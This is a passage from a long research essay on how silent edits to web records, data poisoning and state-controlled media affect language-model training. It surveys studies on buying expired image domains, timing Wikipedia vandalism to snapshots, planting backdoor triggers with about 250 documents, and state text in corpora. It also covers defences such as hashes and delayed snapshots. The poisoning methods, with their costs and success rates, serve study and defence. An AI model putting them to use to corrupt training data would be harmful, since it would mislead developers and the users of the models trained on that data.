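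### What later comparisons lose

Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024) describes a revision to a *New York Times* article that the Archive captured before the block. The article gave a list of reasons, the sixth of which originally presented death as a solution to debt. The newspaper replaced that passage without adding a notice or changing the date. Readers could confirm the change because the Wayback Machine had saved several earlier versions. If the newspaper made the same edit to a new article today, readers would have no earlier Wayback Machine version to compare it with.

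Kirchner and colleagues cite earlier research finding that news sites often changed published articles in ways that went beyond fixing typos and harmless rephrasing. Most publishers that block the Archive probably don't intend to hide these edits, but the block hides them anyway.

Silent revisions are likely to affect local news most. Millions of people read the *Times*, and many libraries and databases hold copies, so somebody may notice if an article changes. A story about a county council may have a few hundred readers and no printed version. If its publisher also blocks Common Crawl, as many news publishers do, a developer may have only the publisher's current text.

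Blocking the crawler doesn't remove captures the Archive already has, but a site's owner can ask the Archive to take them down. A developer who expects to compare old captures should therefore save their contents and hashes while they are still available.

archive.today does not follow publishers' instructions to crawlers, because its operator regards each capture as an action by the user who requested it. For some articles from newspapers that block the Internet Archive, it may therefore hold the only outside copy.

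## Content that changes before a dataset is copied

Some datasets only list web addresses, and each developer downloads whatever those addresses serve that day. Others are snapshots, which keep whatever a page contained when a program copied it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that outsiders could exploit both kinds of dataset to put altered content into training corpora, cheaply and without access to a developer's computers.

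"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" covers deliberate attacks by strangers, which computer scientists call data poisoning. The same gaps also let in silent revisions by a record's own publisher, who does not need to buy anything or time an edit carefully.

### Lists of addresses

LAION-400M is a list of about 408 million image addresses, each with a caption. Maintainers of such lists leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. If the domain name in an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image at that address, while the caption in the list stays the same.

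Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M or a similar list, COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Changing far fewer can affect a model. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, the model misclassified the targeted picture in 60 percent of trials.

Most text corpora include the text itself, so this weakness mainly affects image datasets. Snapshots matter more for text.

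### Brief edits in a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot made during those minutes keeps it permanently. In 2022 the program that made snapshots of English Wikipedia went through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady speed, and took nearly a day. If it reached an article nine hours after starting on 1 June, it would probably reach that article about nine hours after starting on 20 June. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour.

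An attacker would make the edit shortly before the program arrived. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of edit history that this would work for 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. Estimates for editions in other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent.

The 6.5 percent estimate is conservative because it is based on unfavourable timing errors and a single attempt on each article. However, it doesn't account for the blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone from vandalising so many articles in a day. These would be much less of an obstacle to someone who wanted to change one article.

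### Why a failed hash is usually harmless

Carlini and colleagues recommend protecting lists of addresses by publishing a hash of each file alongside its address. The developer's download program hashes each file it receives and discards any whose hash differs from the published one. If the maintainer computed the hash before an attacker bought the domain, the attacker's replacement file will fail the check.

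Hash checks also reject many harmless files, because websites often resize, crop or re-encode images, and any of these changes the hash. The researchers had the original images from Conceptual Captions 3M, a list of 3.3 million images, which they had downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still served an image, but only 1.1 million of those images matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the hashes would have kept a third of the dataset.

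Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack, by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. Comparing hashes flagged two more domains, but their original owners had renewed the lapsed registrations and had only re-encoded the images.

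The researchers did not have the original LAION-400M files, so they could not compare hashes. Instead, they used numerical descriptions of the images made by a model called CLIP, and counted an image as changed if its new description differed from the original one by more than a small threshold. About 175 million images had changed by April 2022, five months after the baseline release, and 183 million had changed by August.

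The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still belonged to their original owners, and others were for sale. None appeared malicious, although a sample of that size could miss a small attack.

Hash checks would have failed for all 175 million images, and for others that had changed too little for CLIP to detect. If an attacker had spent the $60 and replaced 41,000 images, only about one failed check in 4,300 would have been the attacker's work. A failed check is therefore a reason to compare the two versions, but very weak evidence of tampering.

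That comparison requires the old file, which a maintainer who publishes only hashes does not supply. Discarding every mismatch has another drawback for written records, because it removes pages whose publishers openly corrected a mistake as well as those whose publishers concealed a change.

A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the harmless files. But an attacker can design an image to match the original's perceptual hash. Altered text can pass a loose check without any special design. A check that ignores a new advertisement or a corrected comma would probably also ignore the change from "eleven" to "seven" in the flood article, because the two versions have a similarity of 0.98.

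### Random order and delayed release

Carlini and colleagues suggest two ways to protect snapshots. The simpler is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot predict when the program will copy a particular one. A malicious edit then has to survive for much of the snapshot period to have a good chance of being copied. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism and the program spreads the copying over 24 hours, an edit made at a random moment has about a 10 percent chance of being live when the program copies the article.

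This would add little time for English Wikipedia, because the snapshot already took almost a day. Snapshots of small editions finish sooner and would have to run more slowly. The calculation also assumes that the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

The stronger defence is to hold the snapshot for a while after making it and apply any reverts that trusted editors make in that time. On English Wikipedia, editors had reverted about 50 percent of the bad edits in the study within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so holding the snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as many bad edits in it.

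The snapshot would then be a day older, which hardly matters for a corpus that developers may use for years. Deciding whose reverts to trust is harder. If the program applied everyone's reverts, an attacker could use the waiting period to remove accurate text. On Croatian Wikipedia, administrators reverted corrections to distorted articles, so applying their reverts would have restored the distortions.

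Neither method helps with edits that nobody reverts. The changes to Qatar's article lasted because they were hard to notice, and a delay of a day, or even a month, would not have removed them.

### Which defences are in use

By the time Carlini and colleagues revised their paper, six of the datasets they had studied came with SHA-256 hashes of the images: LAION-400M, three parts of LAION-5B, Conceptual Captions 3M and Conceptual 12M. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the download requests they recorded. The check is optional, so the published hashes protect only developers who turn the check on.

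Two older collections of face images, FaceScrub and PubFig, already came with hashes, which PubFig's maintainers added in version 1.2. But most of the popular programs for downloading the two collections did not check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including the image collection of Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes.

For other reasons, Wikimedia stopped making mid-month snapshots in January 2026 and introduced a new set of monthly exports (Wikimedia Foundation, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). An attacker now has one chance a month instead of two to get a bad edit into a snapshot, but an edit that gets in stays in the latest snapshot for longer.

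The new exports draw on a table of every page's current revision. Wikimedia Foundation's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes this table as updating once a day, so the 6.5 percent estimate does not apply to the new exports. But the Foundation's descriptions of the new system mention neither a random order nor a holding period, so a brief edit that is live when the table updates could presumably still enter an export. The Foundation also kept an older file of article text that many programs depend on.

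Developers can add the delay themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* describes a monthly edit history that marks the revisions editors reverted. A developer could take the January snapshot, wait for the next history, and replace each reverted revision with the one before it. Many developers do something simpler. The text corpus *wikimedia_filtered*, for example, uses only the most recent version of each page in the March 2025 snapshots.

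The Wikimedia Foundation publishes hashes of its snapshot files. Developers can use them to confirm that a download arrived intact, but a file passes this check even if it contains an article that somebody vandalised a minute before the snapshot. The lists of hashes can also be incomplete. In September 2025 a user found that one list was 23 kilobytes, compared with 135 the month before.

### Changes made before the hash

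A matching hash rules out only changes made after somebody computed it, so its date matters as much as the match.

The maintainers of LAION-400M added hashes only after Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness in 2022, when more than 40 percent of the images had already changed. If they computed the hashes from a later download, an image can match its hash and still differ from the one the original caption described.

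Files can change even before a new dataset is released. The developers of COYO-700M spent almost a year collecting it. Carlini and colleagues found that, on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought expired domains that hosted 0.1 percent of its images. Hashes computed at the end of collection would have covered whatever those domains served by then, so a maintainer needs to hash each file when collecting it.

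The publisher may also make the change itself. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, regularly releases its posts as a data dump. *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31*, which was produced by volunteers, says that the company began inserting watermarks or junk posts into the official files with the 30 June 2025 release, though apparently not in the December release. The company also publishes checksums, which are hashes of the files, but a matching checksum would only confirm that a developer had received the files as Stack Exchange published them, including any posts that no user had written.

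The volunteers listed the known insertions so that others can filter them out. Doing the same for an article that its author revised before the first capture would require an earlier copy or dated proof of its original content.

### What 250 documents did

No defence catches everything, so it matters how much altered text can enter a model's training data before its answers change. The best-known result comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in every size of model they tested.

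The experiments used models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each planted document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The trained models wrote normally unless a prompt contained the trigger phrase, which made them produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

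In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley cites the study as evidence that planted data could make a system give false answers or leak sensitive information, but the experiment tested neither effect.

It also does not show that 250 documents can change a model's account of an event. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document contradicts what follows it. A revised account of a war or an election competes with every other description of the same events, and it has to influence answers to ordinary questions, which contain no trigger.

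The effect would then have to survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this for the models they trained from scratch. In a related experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened its effect.

### Planting a preference during pretraining

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions instead of triggers. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained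 without the planted passages did so slightly more than half the time.

The table shows the increase, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest models before and after instruction tuning, which is additional training that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Planted share of tokens | 65 million parameters, before | After | 1.3 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
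| 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lowest share, the largest model saw about 520,000 planted tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. These tokens moved its preferences by 11 points, but most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning. The models and tests are too different for an exact comparison, but changing a model's view on a topic that already has plenty of text in the corpus seems much harder than teaching it to respond to a meaningless phrase.

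An outsider's text also has to get into the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attempt to add text by commenting on a random web page would succeed 0.13 percent of the time. Only 3.4 percent of pages had comments, text extraction kept about 72 percent of the inserted comments, and filters modelled on Olmo 3's kept 5.5 percent of the remaining pages. The same filters kept 7.2 percent of pages with genuine comments, so they barely distinguished inserted comments from genuine ones.

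A publisher does not need a comment section to revise its own article, though the filters will still discard most pages. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing captures of a page from different crawls and treating new comments as a higher risk. The same comparison would reveal a revised article if the crawler had visited before the revision.

### How much of the evidence is false

The share of false statements about a particular fact may matter more than their share of the whole corpus. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained finished models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time when 10 percent of the statements were false, 27 to 33 percent when half were false, and more than 55 percent when at least 90 percent were false.

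The additional training data contained only these statements, so the exact percentages will not apply to an ordinary corpus. But the pattern suggests that obscure records are the most exposed. Thousands of pages describe a famous disaster, so one revised article would probably have little effect. The newspaper's article may be the only source on a flood in a small town. If deduplication keeps only the newest version, the only death toll in the corpus will be seven, and a model could learn that figure whether or not it is correct.

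### A changed account of the Australian bushfires

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) comes closest to testing a changed account of a real event. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales announced that 183 people faced legal action over fire-related offences, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

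The researchers trained a model further on 100 short passages from the misleading posts, mixed into 256,000 tokens of text. They trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. Each group of models then produced 36 answers to requests such as a summary of the fires or a public briefing. The models trained on the misleading posts produced 15 answers stating that people had been arrested for arson, compared with three after corrected training and one after neutral training. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson.

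Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a developer who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58 percent of answers when the passages gave the correct figure of 24, and in 67 percent when they gave the false figure of 183. Passages that combined the false figure with the correct wording about charges never led to false claims of arrests. For this story, the wording mattered far more than the number. That is a reason for concern about revisions like Ruwiki's, where editors changed how articles described the war and the sanctions.

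The misleading passages made up 1.76 percent of the training text. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's final mix, the same share would be more than 100 billion tokens about a single claim. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a developer who updates a finished model on a small, specialised collection than to one who trains from scratch on the whole web. It also covers only one family of claims and one model, with three training runs for each condition.

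Correcting a model afterwards may not undo all the damage. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities and then retrained them on the true ones. They tested the models with direct questions and with a game in which a fixed program used the model's answers to yes-or-no questions to pick the capital from eight cards.

When the false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training text, the retrained models ranked the right capital higher in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons. But they led the program to the right card only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that received the same retraining but had never seen the false statements did so 88.4 percent of the time.

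When the researchers instead added the false statements alongside the true ones, accuracy in the game after retraining was 82.7 percent. If that result holds for ordinary records, a developer who finds two versions of an article has a reason to keep both in the corpus, each with its date, rather than only the newer one.

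## What state-shaped text does to language models

Researchers chose the passages used in the poisoning experiments. Governments have added far more text to the web through the media they control, and commercial models have already learned from some of it. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced such text from an open training corpus to the answers of commercial models.

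The six studies are the best evidence so far of how much a powerful institution can change a model's answers through text that the model's developer collected from the web. They do not concern silent revision, because the state's articles were new when newspapers printed them.

### State-coordinated text in an open corpus

The researchers started with two collections of Chinese news articles, which they call state-coordinated media. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that some of the researchers had earlier traced to scripts written by the central government. The other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought.

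They then looked for the same text in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if their five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Even among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw signs of copying in 86 percent and the other in 95 percent.

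About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, 3.28 to 23.98 percent matched, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. State text can therefore be a small share of a corpus overall but a large share of its documents on one subject.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so removing state media by domain, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did with Russian outlets, would miss most of them. Most matches were not full reprints, and many were web pages that combined a passage of state text with unrelated material. CulturaX's developers had already deduplicated the corpus, but these pages differ too much from one another for a near-duplicate search to catch.

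The team's most quoted figure is that state-coordinated text was 41 times as common in the corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. For that figure, the team counted Wikipedia pages by web address, which misses copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. A fairer comparison, which searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, gave a ratio of 12.

A newspaper article based on a government script can be authentic in that the newspaper did publish it in that form. But its identity is incomplete if the byline does not reveal who wrote the script, and a web page that repeats a paragraph of it may not name the newspaper. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

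### Phrases that commercial models had memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could reproduce the state's text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's continuation was close to the real one.

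The five models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The memorised state phrases included slogans about Xi Jinping Thought, and the memorised ordinary phrases included copyright disclaimers from websites.

Since a slogan may appear on thousands of pages, a correct completion shows that a model has probably seen the phrase, but not where. The researchers therefore repeated the test with randomly chosen short paragraphs from scripted articles, and the models could recite some of those too.

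### Adding scripted news to a model's training

Neither test shows that the state's text changed any answers. For that, the researchers needed to control what a model learned from. They took Llama 2 13b, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length
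- ordinary CulturaX documents of similar length, excluding any that matched state-coordinated text

They then gave every copy the same instruction-following training in English and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a copy trained without the extra Chinese documents. A score of 50 percent would mean no difference.

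The researchers first tested the models after 6,400 scripted articles, when the score was almost 80 percent. All three sets raised the score, so some of the increase came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, but the scripted articles raised it the most.

The models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show the difference. The original model and the one trained on ordinary documents both called China autocratic. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. The model trained on the other state-controlled news answered that China was not an autocracy but described its system as a hybrid.

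The comparison between the two kinds of news is the most useful part for studying revised records. Both sets came from media under the same government and covered similar topics in the same years, so the difference in their effects must come mostly from what the articles said and how they said it. Tian and Rizoiu also found that wording mattered more than a false number in their bushfire experiment. But the scripted articles were not edited versions of the others, and they were all slanted in the same direction.

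The experiment probably overstates the effect in ordinary training. A model tends to be influenced more by recent training documents, and this one was trained on the Chinese news after everything except the instructions. The score also records how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1 and with instruction training in Chinese, but they do not know how closely any of these setups resembles what commercial developers do.

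### The same questions in Chinese and English

The added articles had the strongest effect when the researchers asked questions in Chinese. The effect was weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean, whose writing shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should also be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

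To check this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers, and nine research assistants compared each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, about what guessing would produce.

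When a language model judged the answers, the Chinese answer won 68.8 percent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2 percent for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. The difference also appeared with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These audits do not isolate state media as the cause. People who write in Chinese may hold more favourable views of China, or avoid criticism because it is dangerous. A company's later training may also work differently in each language. The judges did not assess accuracy, and a more favourable answer is not necessarily a less accurate one.

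### The comparison of 37 countries

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, so that one country's media would probably dominate the text in that language. For each country, they put about 134 questions on its government, institutions and leaders to four models, in English and in the national language.

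In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than the English answers. In the freest countries, the language made little difference or the national-language answers were more critical.

The pattern remained when the comparison language was Spanish instead of English. It mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country itself, so the pattern is not just a result of some languages producing more positive answers about everything.

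This is still a correlation across 37 countries, and only six of them (India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Turkey and Vietnam) are in the lowest category of press freedom. Less free countries also differ from freer ones in wealth, how much text exists in their languages, and what people dare to write. Governments with strong control both publish their own material and suppress criticism, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

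Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive and that each result has other possible explanations, but they argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together. This inference is reasonable, especially since the added-training experiment shows that the mechanism can work. The size of the effect in commercial models remains unknown, because nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media.

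### The replication on newer models

The team ran its audits between November 2023 and February 2025, but the paper took so long to publish that the models were out of date. The researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the companies have essentially retired those models. The team therefore repeated the audits on newer models and put the results on a website when the paper appeared.

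*Model Audit*, a page on that site, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, whose Chinese answers won only 59 percent of the time. Its English answers already strongly favoured China. Comparing languages can miss a bias that a model has in all of them, so the researchers added *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares different models' answers in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

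The comparison of countries also held up. *Cross-National Audit* excluded every question that a model had refused to answer in either language, which the paper had not done. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. If models refuse the most sensitive questions most often, the remaining answers may misrepresent the models that refuse often.

*Memorization Evidence* also reports that newer and larger models recited more of the state phrases. Some of that increase may come from a change in the test, because only the newer models received an instruction to continue the text without commenting on it. The added instruction does not affect the comparison within each model, which again recited more of the state phrases than of ordinary web text.

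### State media in 118 million web pages

Waight and colleagues searched for copied text wherever it appeared. In a study published in October 2026, Li and colleagues counted pages on state media websites in 114 languages. They used the English and multilingual versions of the FineWeb corpus and labeled outlets using State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of each outlet. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

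Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, with two sudden increases. The first came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones stayed about the same. The second came in late 2024, when publishers blocked crawlers.

State media as a whole made up only 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025, with a peak of about 0.6 percent in early 2017. Based on both sets of figures, controlled outlets supplied about 0.14 percent of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18 percent in 2025, a less dramatic change than the 93 percent suggests. Independent public media fell from about 0.22 percent to 0.01 percent. Over the whole period, the main change was that independent public media almost disappeared from the corpus.

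The study applies State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to pages from every year, so the labels can be wrong for older pages. The clearest example is the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. State Media Monitor moved the agency from independent to controlled in 2025, so the study counts even a 2013 Voice of America article as controlled. The change affects about 9 million of the 79 million English pages.

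The trend also appears with the 2022 labels, but those are fixed too. Only a separate rating for each year would show how much control governments had when the outlets published the articles.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. The table shows each language's share of all pages in the multilingual corpus and how many of its pages came from state-controlled outlets.

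| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

For Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian, nearly all the remaining state media pages came from unlabeled outlets, not independent ones. The Uyghur part of the corpus has only about 166,000 pages, so state media's 17.8 percent is roughly 30,000 pages. One outlet that rewrote its archive could change a noticeable share of a model's Uyghur training text.

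A high controlled share does not mean that the text comes from the government of the country where people speak the language. American outlets account for about 208,000 pages in the multilingual corpus, and nearly all of them count as controlled under the 2025 labels. A developer would have to check which outlets supplied the pages before drawing conclusions about a language.

The 0.2 percent for Chinese is much lower than the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora, but the main reason is probably that Li and colleagues counted only the outlets' own websites, whereas most of the matching text in CulturaX was on other sites.

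Li and colleagues also tested state media in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model consults supplied documents while answering. They asked four models about 251 disputed territories. When the models received articles only from the country associated with the question's language, their answers shifted towards that country's claims. Articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages. Retrieval doesn't change the model, so the result does not show how the same articles would affect a model trained on them.

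### Why changing a record differs from adding one

These studies measure the presence or effect of added text, or the combined effect of everything a state publishes and suppresses. None measures how altering or deleting an old record affects a model.

Li and colleagues looked at 3,000 articles that appeared more than once in their data under the same address. In 59 percent of cases the copies were identical, and in the rest they differed slightly in headers, footers or page layout. This suggests that state outlets rarely rewrite articles between visits by the crawler. But the researchers were checking for duplicates rather than revisions, and their check could not detect a change made before the first capture. An article that an outlet deleted after one capture would not have been in the sample.

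Altering a document in the corpus adds new evidence and removes old evidence, whereas adding a document removes nothing. The difference is negligible for a famous event. If 100 documents give the same death toll for a flood, a different figure would appear in 1 of 101 documents after an addition and in 1 of 100 after an alteration.

Whether a new figure is added to the corpus or replaces the old one matters a great deal for an obscure event. If only one article reports a flood, adding a second with a different figure leaves the corpus evenly split, but altering the first leaves only the new figure. Churina and colleagues' models gave the false answer far more often when nearly all the statements were false than when half were, which suggests that experiments with added text could underestimate the effect of altering a rare record.

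The effect of deletion is harder to predict. A model that never saw the flood article might say it doesn't know, invent a figure, or rely on a less accurate source. Waight and colleagues cite earlier research on censorship and language models, but censorship also stops people from publishing, so its effect differs from that of removing published records.

### An experiment with original and revised records

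To measure the effect directly, researchers would train one model on a corpus containing the original records and another on the same corpus with the revised versions in their place. Both models would start from the same parameters, process the documents in the same order and receive the same instruction training afterwards.

Ruwiki would be a good source of material. Its editors changed the text of about 18,500 articles, and researchers can recover the last revision of each article that Ruwiki shared with Russian Wikipedia. The original corpus would contain those shared revisions, and the revised corpus would contain Ruwiki's text.

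Many websites copy Wikipedia, so the researchers would also have to find copies of the original articles elsewhere in the revised corpus. Otherwise the second model would learn from both versions. They would need to search for the text itself, because a list of domains would miss most copies, as it did in CulturaX.

To test the effect of deletion, researchers could include in the first corpus the Chinese court judgments that Liebman and colleagues saved before they disappeared from the public site. The second corpus would have unrelated text of the same length in their place, so that both models train on the same amount of text.

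The test should include questions about the changed articles and about similar unchanged ones. Suppose the model trained on original records places 90 of 100 relabelled villages in Ukraine, and the model trained on revised records places 60 there. For 100 villages with unchanged articles, the figures are 90 and 88. The revision then accounts for about 28 of the 30 percentage points, because the models also differ by 2 points on the unchanged articles. The researchers would need to repeat the training several times with different random settings to check that the gap was not due to chance.

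Evaluations should score authenticity and truth separately, because a single accuracy score would hide the effect on each. For the flood article, one question would be what death toll the newspaper reported on 4 March, and another would be how many people died. If the later figure of seven is right, the model trained on the revised article might do worse on the first question and better on the second.

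Another pair of corpora could leave out all other documents about the same events, to measure how much those documents protect a model. A separate corpus could include both versions with their dates, to test whether keeping the history is better than choosing one version.

Waight and colleagues wanted to vary a large model's training data directly, but training many such models from scratch was too expensive. Training smaller models, like those in Graf and colleagues' study of planted opinions, is affordable.

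The size of the corpus would also affect the result. If the average Ruwiki article had 1,000 tokens, the 18,500 revised articles would total 18.5 million tokens, or about 0.0003 percent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's training mix. That is less than a third of the smallest share Graf and colleagues tested, and most of the effect they found at that smallest share disappeared after instruction tuning. Researchers could start with a small Russian corpus, where the revised articles would make up a much larger share, then add other text until the difference between the two models disappeared.

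## Filtering by publisher and documenting sources

Nobody has run such an experiment, so developers have to decide what to do with text from governments they distrust without knowing how much it would change their models. Tilde, a language technology company in Latvia, chose to remove much of it from the training data for TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages, including Russian. *TildeOpen LLM* explains how the developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, which they believe nobody had done before.

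### How TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian text

The developers combined existing web corpora, including CulturaX and FineWeb 2, and examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language. For every language, they then removed documents from domains on public blocklists or their own lists. This step also targeted pornography, spam and other unwanted sites.

The lists relied partly on legal decisions to identify propaganda. In March 2022 the Council of the European Union banned the broadcast and distribution of content from several outlets controlled by the Russian state. The EU's General Court upheld the ban that July in a case brought by RT France. Latvia's media regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council, has restricted access to other domains linked to Russian state media. The developers also removed the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Russian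 propaganda in many languages.

The developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in Russian when they examined the remaining text, so they added a second step for Russian alone. It used a statistical method called Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which finds clusters of words that tend to occur in the same documents. One cluster might include "army", "missile" and "front", and another "flour", "oven" and "butter". The developers built 200 clusters and deleted the documents in any cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

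This filtering removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents. The final corpus had 77.5 billion Russian tokens, so the deleted documents contained about 4 billion tokens if they were of average length.

### The developers' reasons and the missing measurement

One reason to filter by publisher was the amount of propaganda. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 propaganda websites. Later investigators counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 alone and concluded that they were mainly meant to get into AI training data, not to reach human readers. An audit of ten chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. But a chatbot that searches the web can pick up a story while answering, so the audit does not show that the models learned these stories in training.

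The other reason was Russian law. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and the state also restricts what people can publish about LGBT subjects. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so the developers expected its coverage of both subjects to reflect the state's position far more often than Russian speakers' real opinions.

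They did not measure whether the filter changed the model's answers, because training took about 1.5 million GPU hours and they considered comparison models too expensive to train. They also did not test for political bias, because most available tests are in English and none they reviewed covers Latvian or Lithuanian. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda.

The developers could have checked the filter with less work by reading a few hundred of the deleted documents and counting how many contained propaganda. They could also have compared two small models, one trained with the filter and one without.

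### What domain lists and topic clusters miss

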